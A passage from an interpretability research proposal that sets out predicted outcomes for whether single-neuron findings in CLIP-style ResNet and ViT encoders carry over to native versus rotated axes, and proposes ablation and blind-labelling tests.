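|---|---|---|---|
| Native better | Native better | No difference | Findings about single neurons carry over to the MLPs but not to the residual stream, as the architecture suggests. |
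| Native better | Native better | Native better | Training has also aligned subjects with axes that the architecture leaves arbitrary. |
| Native better | No difference | No difference | The representation carries over but the neuron doesn't. An elementwise nonlinearity isn't enough to align subjects with axes. |
| No difference | No difference | No difference | The 2021 neurons are examples of meaningful directions, which are just as easy to find elsewhere. |
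| Either result | No difference | Native better | This would be surprising, and outlier coordinates would be the first thing to check. |

If the classifier succeeds in the ResNet but fails at every layer of the ViT, even the representation hasn't carried over in a simple linear form. If it fails only in the early layers, the ViT may connect the different forms in later ones.

Researchers could use the same images to mean-ablate the best unit and see whether the score for its subject falls more than the scores for other subjects, then do the same with the best rotated axis and the classifier's direction. If a neuron detects lighthouses in every form but removing it hardly changes the lighthouse score, "lighthouse" is still a good label, but the encoder can work without that neuron. To test a list of labels, some people would label native and rotated axes without knowing which were which, and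 others would use those labels to predict activations on new images, including images that produce only moderate activations.

The outcome in the table's top row is the most likely, perhaps with a small advantage for native residual coordinates like the one de Varda and colleagues measured in language models. Most of the work could start without training anything, because OpenAI has released the weights of both kinds of encoder.
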